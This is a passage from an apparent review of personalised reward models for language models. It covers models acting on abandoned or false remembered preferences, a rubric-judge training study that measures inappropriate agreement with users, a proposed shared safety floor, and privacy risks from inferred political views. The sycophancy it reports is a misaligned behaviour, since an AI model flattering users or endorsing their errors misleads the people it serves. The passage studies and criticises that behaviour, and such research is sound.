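A personalised model can also keep acting on preferences that the user has given up. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed annotators 500 conversations in which a user's preference was settled, had become uncertain or had changed. The annotators chose a response that simply acted on the remembered preference 90% of the time when it was settled, but only 9% of the time when it was uncertain and 6% when it had changed. Among responses from eight language models, 59% mainly acted on the remembered preference when it was uncertain and 52% when it had changed.

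Drafting five responses and keeping the best one didn't help consistently, even though the same models recognised a suitable response more than 80% of the time when they had four to choose from. Dey and colleagues had more success training on a reward based on the annotators' choices in each situation. This closed a third of the gap in how acceptable the responses were to unfamiliar simulated users, beyond what ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

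The user may never have had the remembered preference. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions based on plausible but false memories of a user, to test whether a model accepts or rejects those memories.

### Striking out a criterion

One reply to the objection is that a written rubric lets someone find and remove a criterion such as "agrees with the user". This works only if the written criteria determine the score, which is uncertain for reasoning chains.

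Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to testing the idea. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama on scores from a language model that followed a rubric. They picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and for each one had Claude Opus write a rubric that emphasised the value and another that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the Llama agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases with the rubrics that emphasised the values, 36.9% with the opposite rubrics, and 37.9% with a neutral judge.

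Using a neutral judge instead of a rubric that encourages agreement prevented about two bad answers in a hundred, but most of the inappropriate agreement remained. The gap between the opposing rubrics grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so the choice of rubric might matter more in longer training. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

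The criterion can also be hard to spot. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", but a user who saw only "social harmony, 15%" would have little reason to remove it. A user who enjoys agreement may want to keep it even after reading the full text.

### A shared minimum standard

Another reply is to personalise only among responses that meet a standard set for everyone. The system would choose the response with the highest r_u(x, y) from those whose shared score s(x, y) is at least some threshold τ. The teacher could still choose the tone, length and examples, but a high personal reward would not make up for a false claim or dangerous advice.

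A weighted sum doesn't give this protection. In both of Zhang and colleagues' published analyses for one P-GenRM user, safety has a weight of 5%, and the reason given in one is that the user "hasn't highlighted safety concerns". But someone who never mentions safety may take it for granted. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for safety and 9 on everything else, while a safe one scores 10 for safety and 8 on everything else. With safety weighted at 5%, the dangerous answer gets the higher total, 8.6 against 8.1. A minimum safety score of 5 would rule it out before the personal weights were applied.

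None of these studies tested such a minimum, and it may not be enough. It would need a checker that reliably detects bad answers. If 20 of 64 drafts fail the standard and the checker misses 5% of failures, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through, and a personal reward that favours flattery may then choose it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples, but in their experiments with user profiles it was given notes on whether each claim was valid, which a working system wouldn't have.

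A minimum standard fitted to pooled votes from Chatbot Arena could itself favour agreement with mistaken moral claims. One based on expert fact-checks would avoid that, but it couldn't settle whether someone behaved badly towards a friend. A broad standard would also bring back the majority's tastes. Limiting it to clear falsehoods and serious harm therefore makes more sense, though this would still allow much everyday flattery.

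Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction. A reward model could similarly use the pooled score for such questions, as long as it can identify them.

### What a history reveals

A personalised reward model also creates a privacy risk, because a history kept to learn which answers someone prefers reveals other things about them. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess students' political views from two weeks of ordinary chatbot use, mostly for things like coursework, writing and everyday advice. The students rated the guesses at least somewhat accurate 71% of the time for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.

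A written persona lets a user see such guesses and object to them, but anyone else with access to the persona can read them too. Deleting a sentence from the persona may not help for long if the system keeps the user's history and can infer the same thing again. P-GenRM's use of similar users' histories raises another concern, since one person's past choices then help to score answers for someone else.
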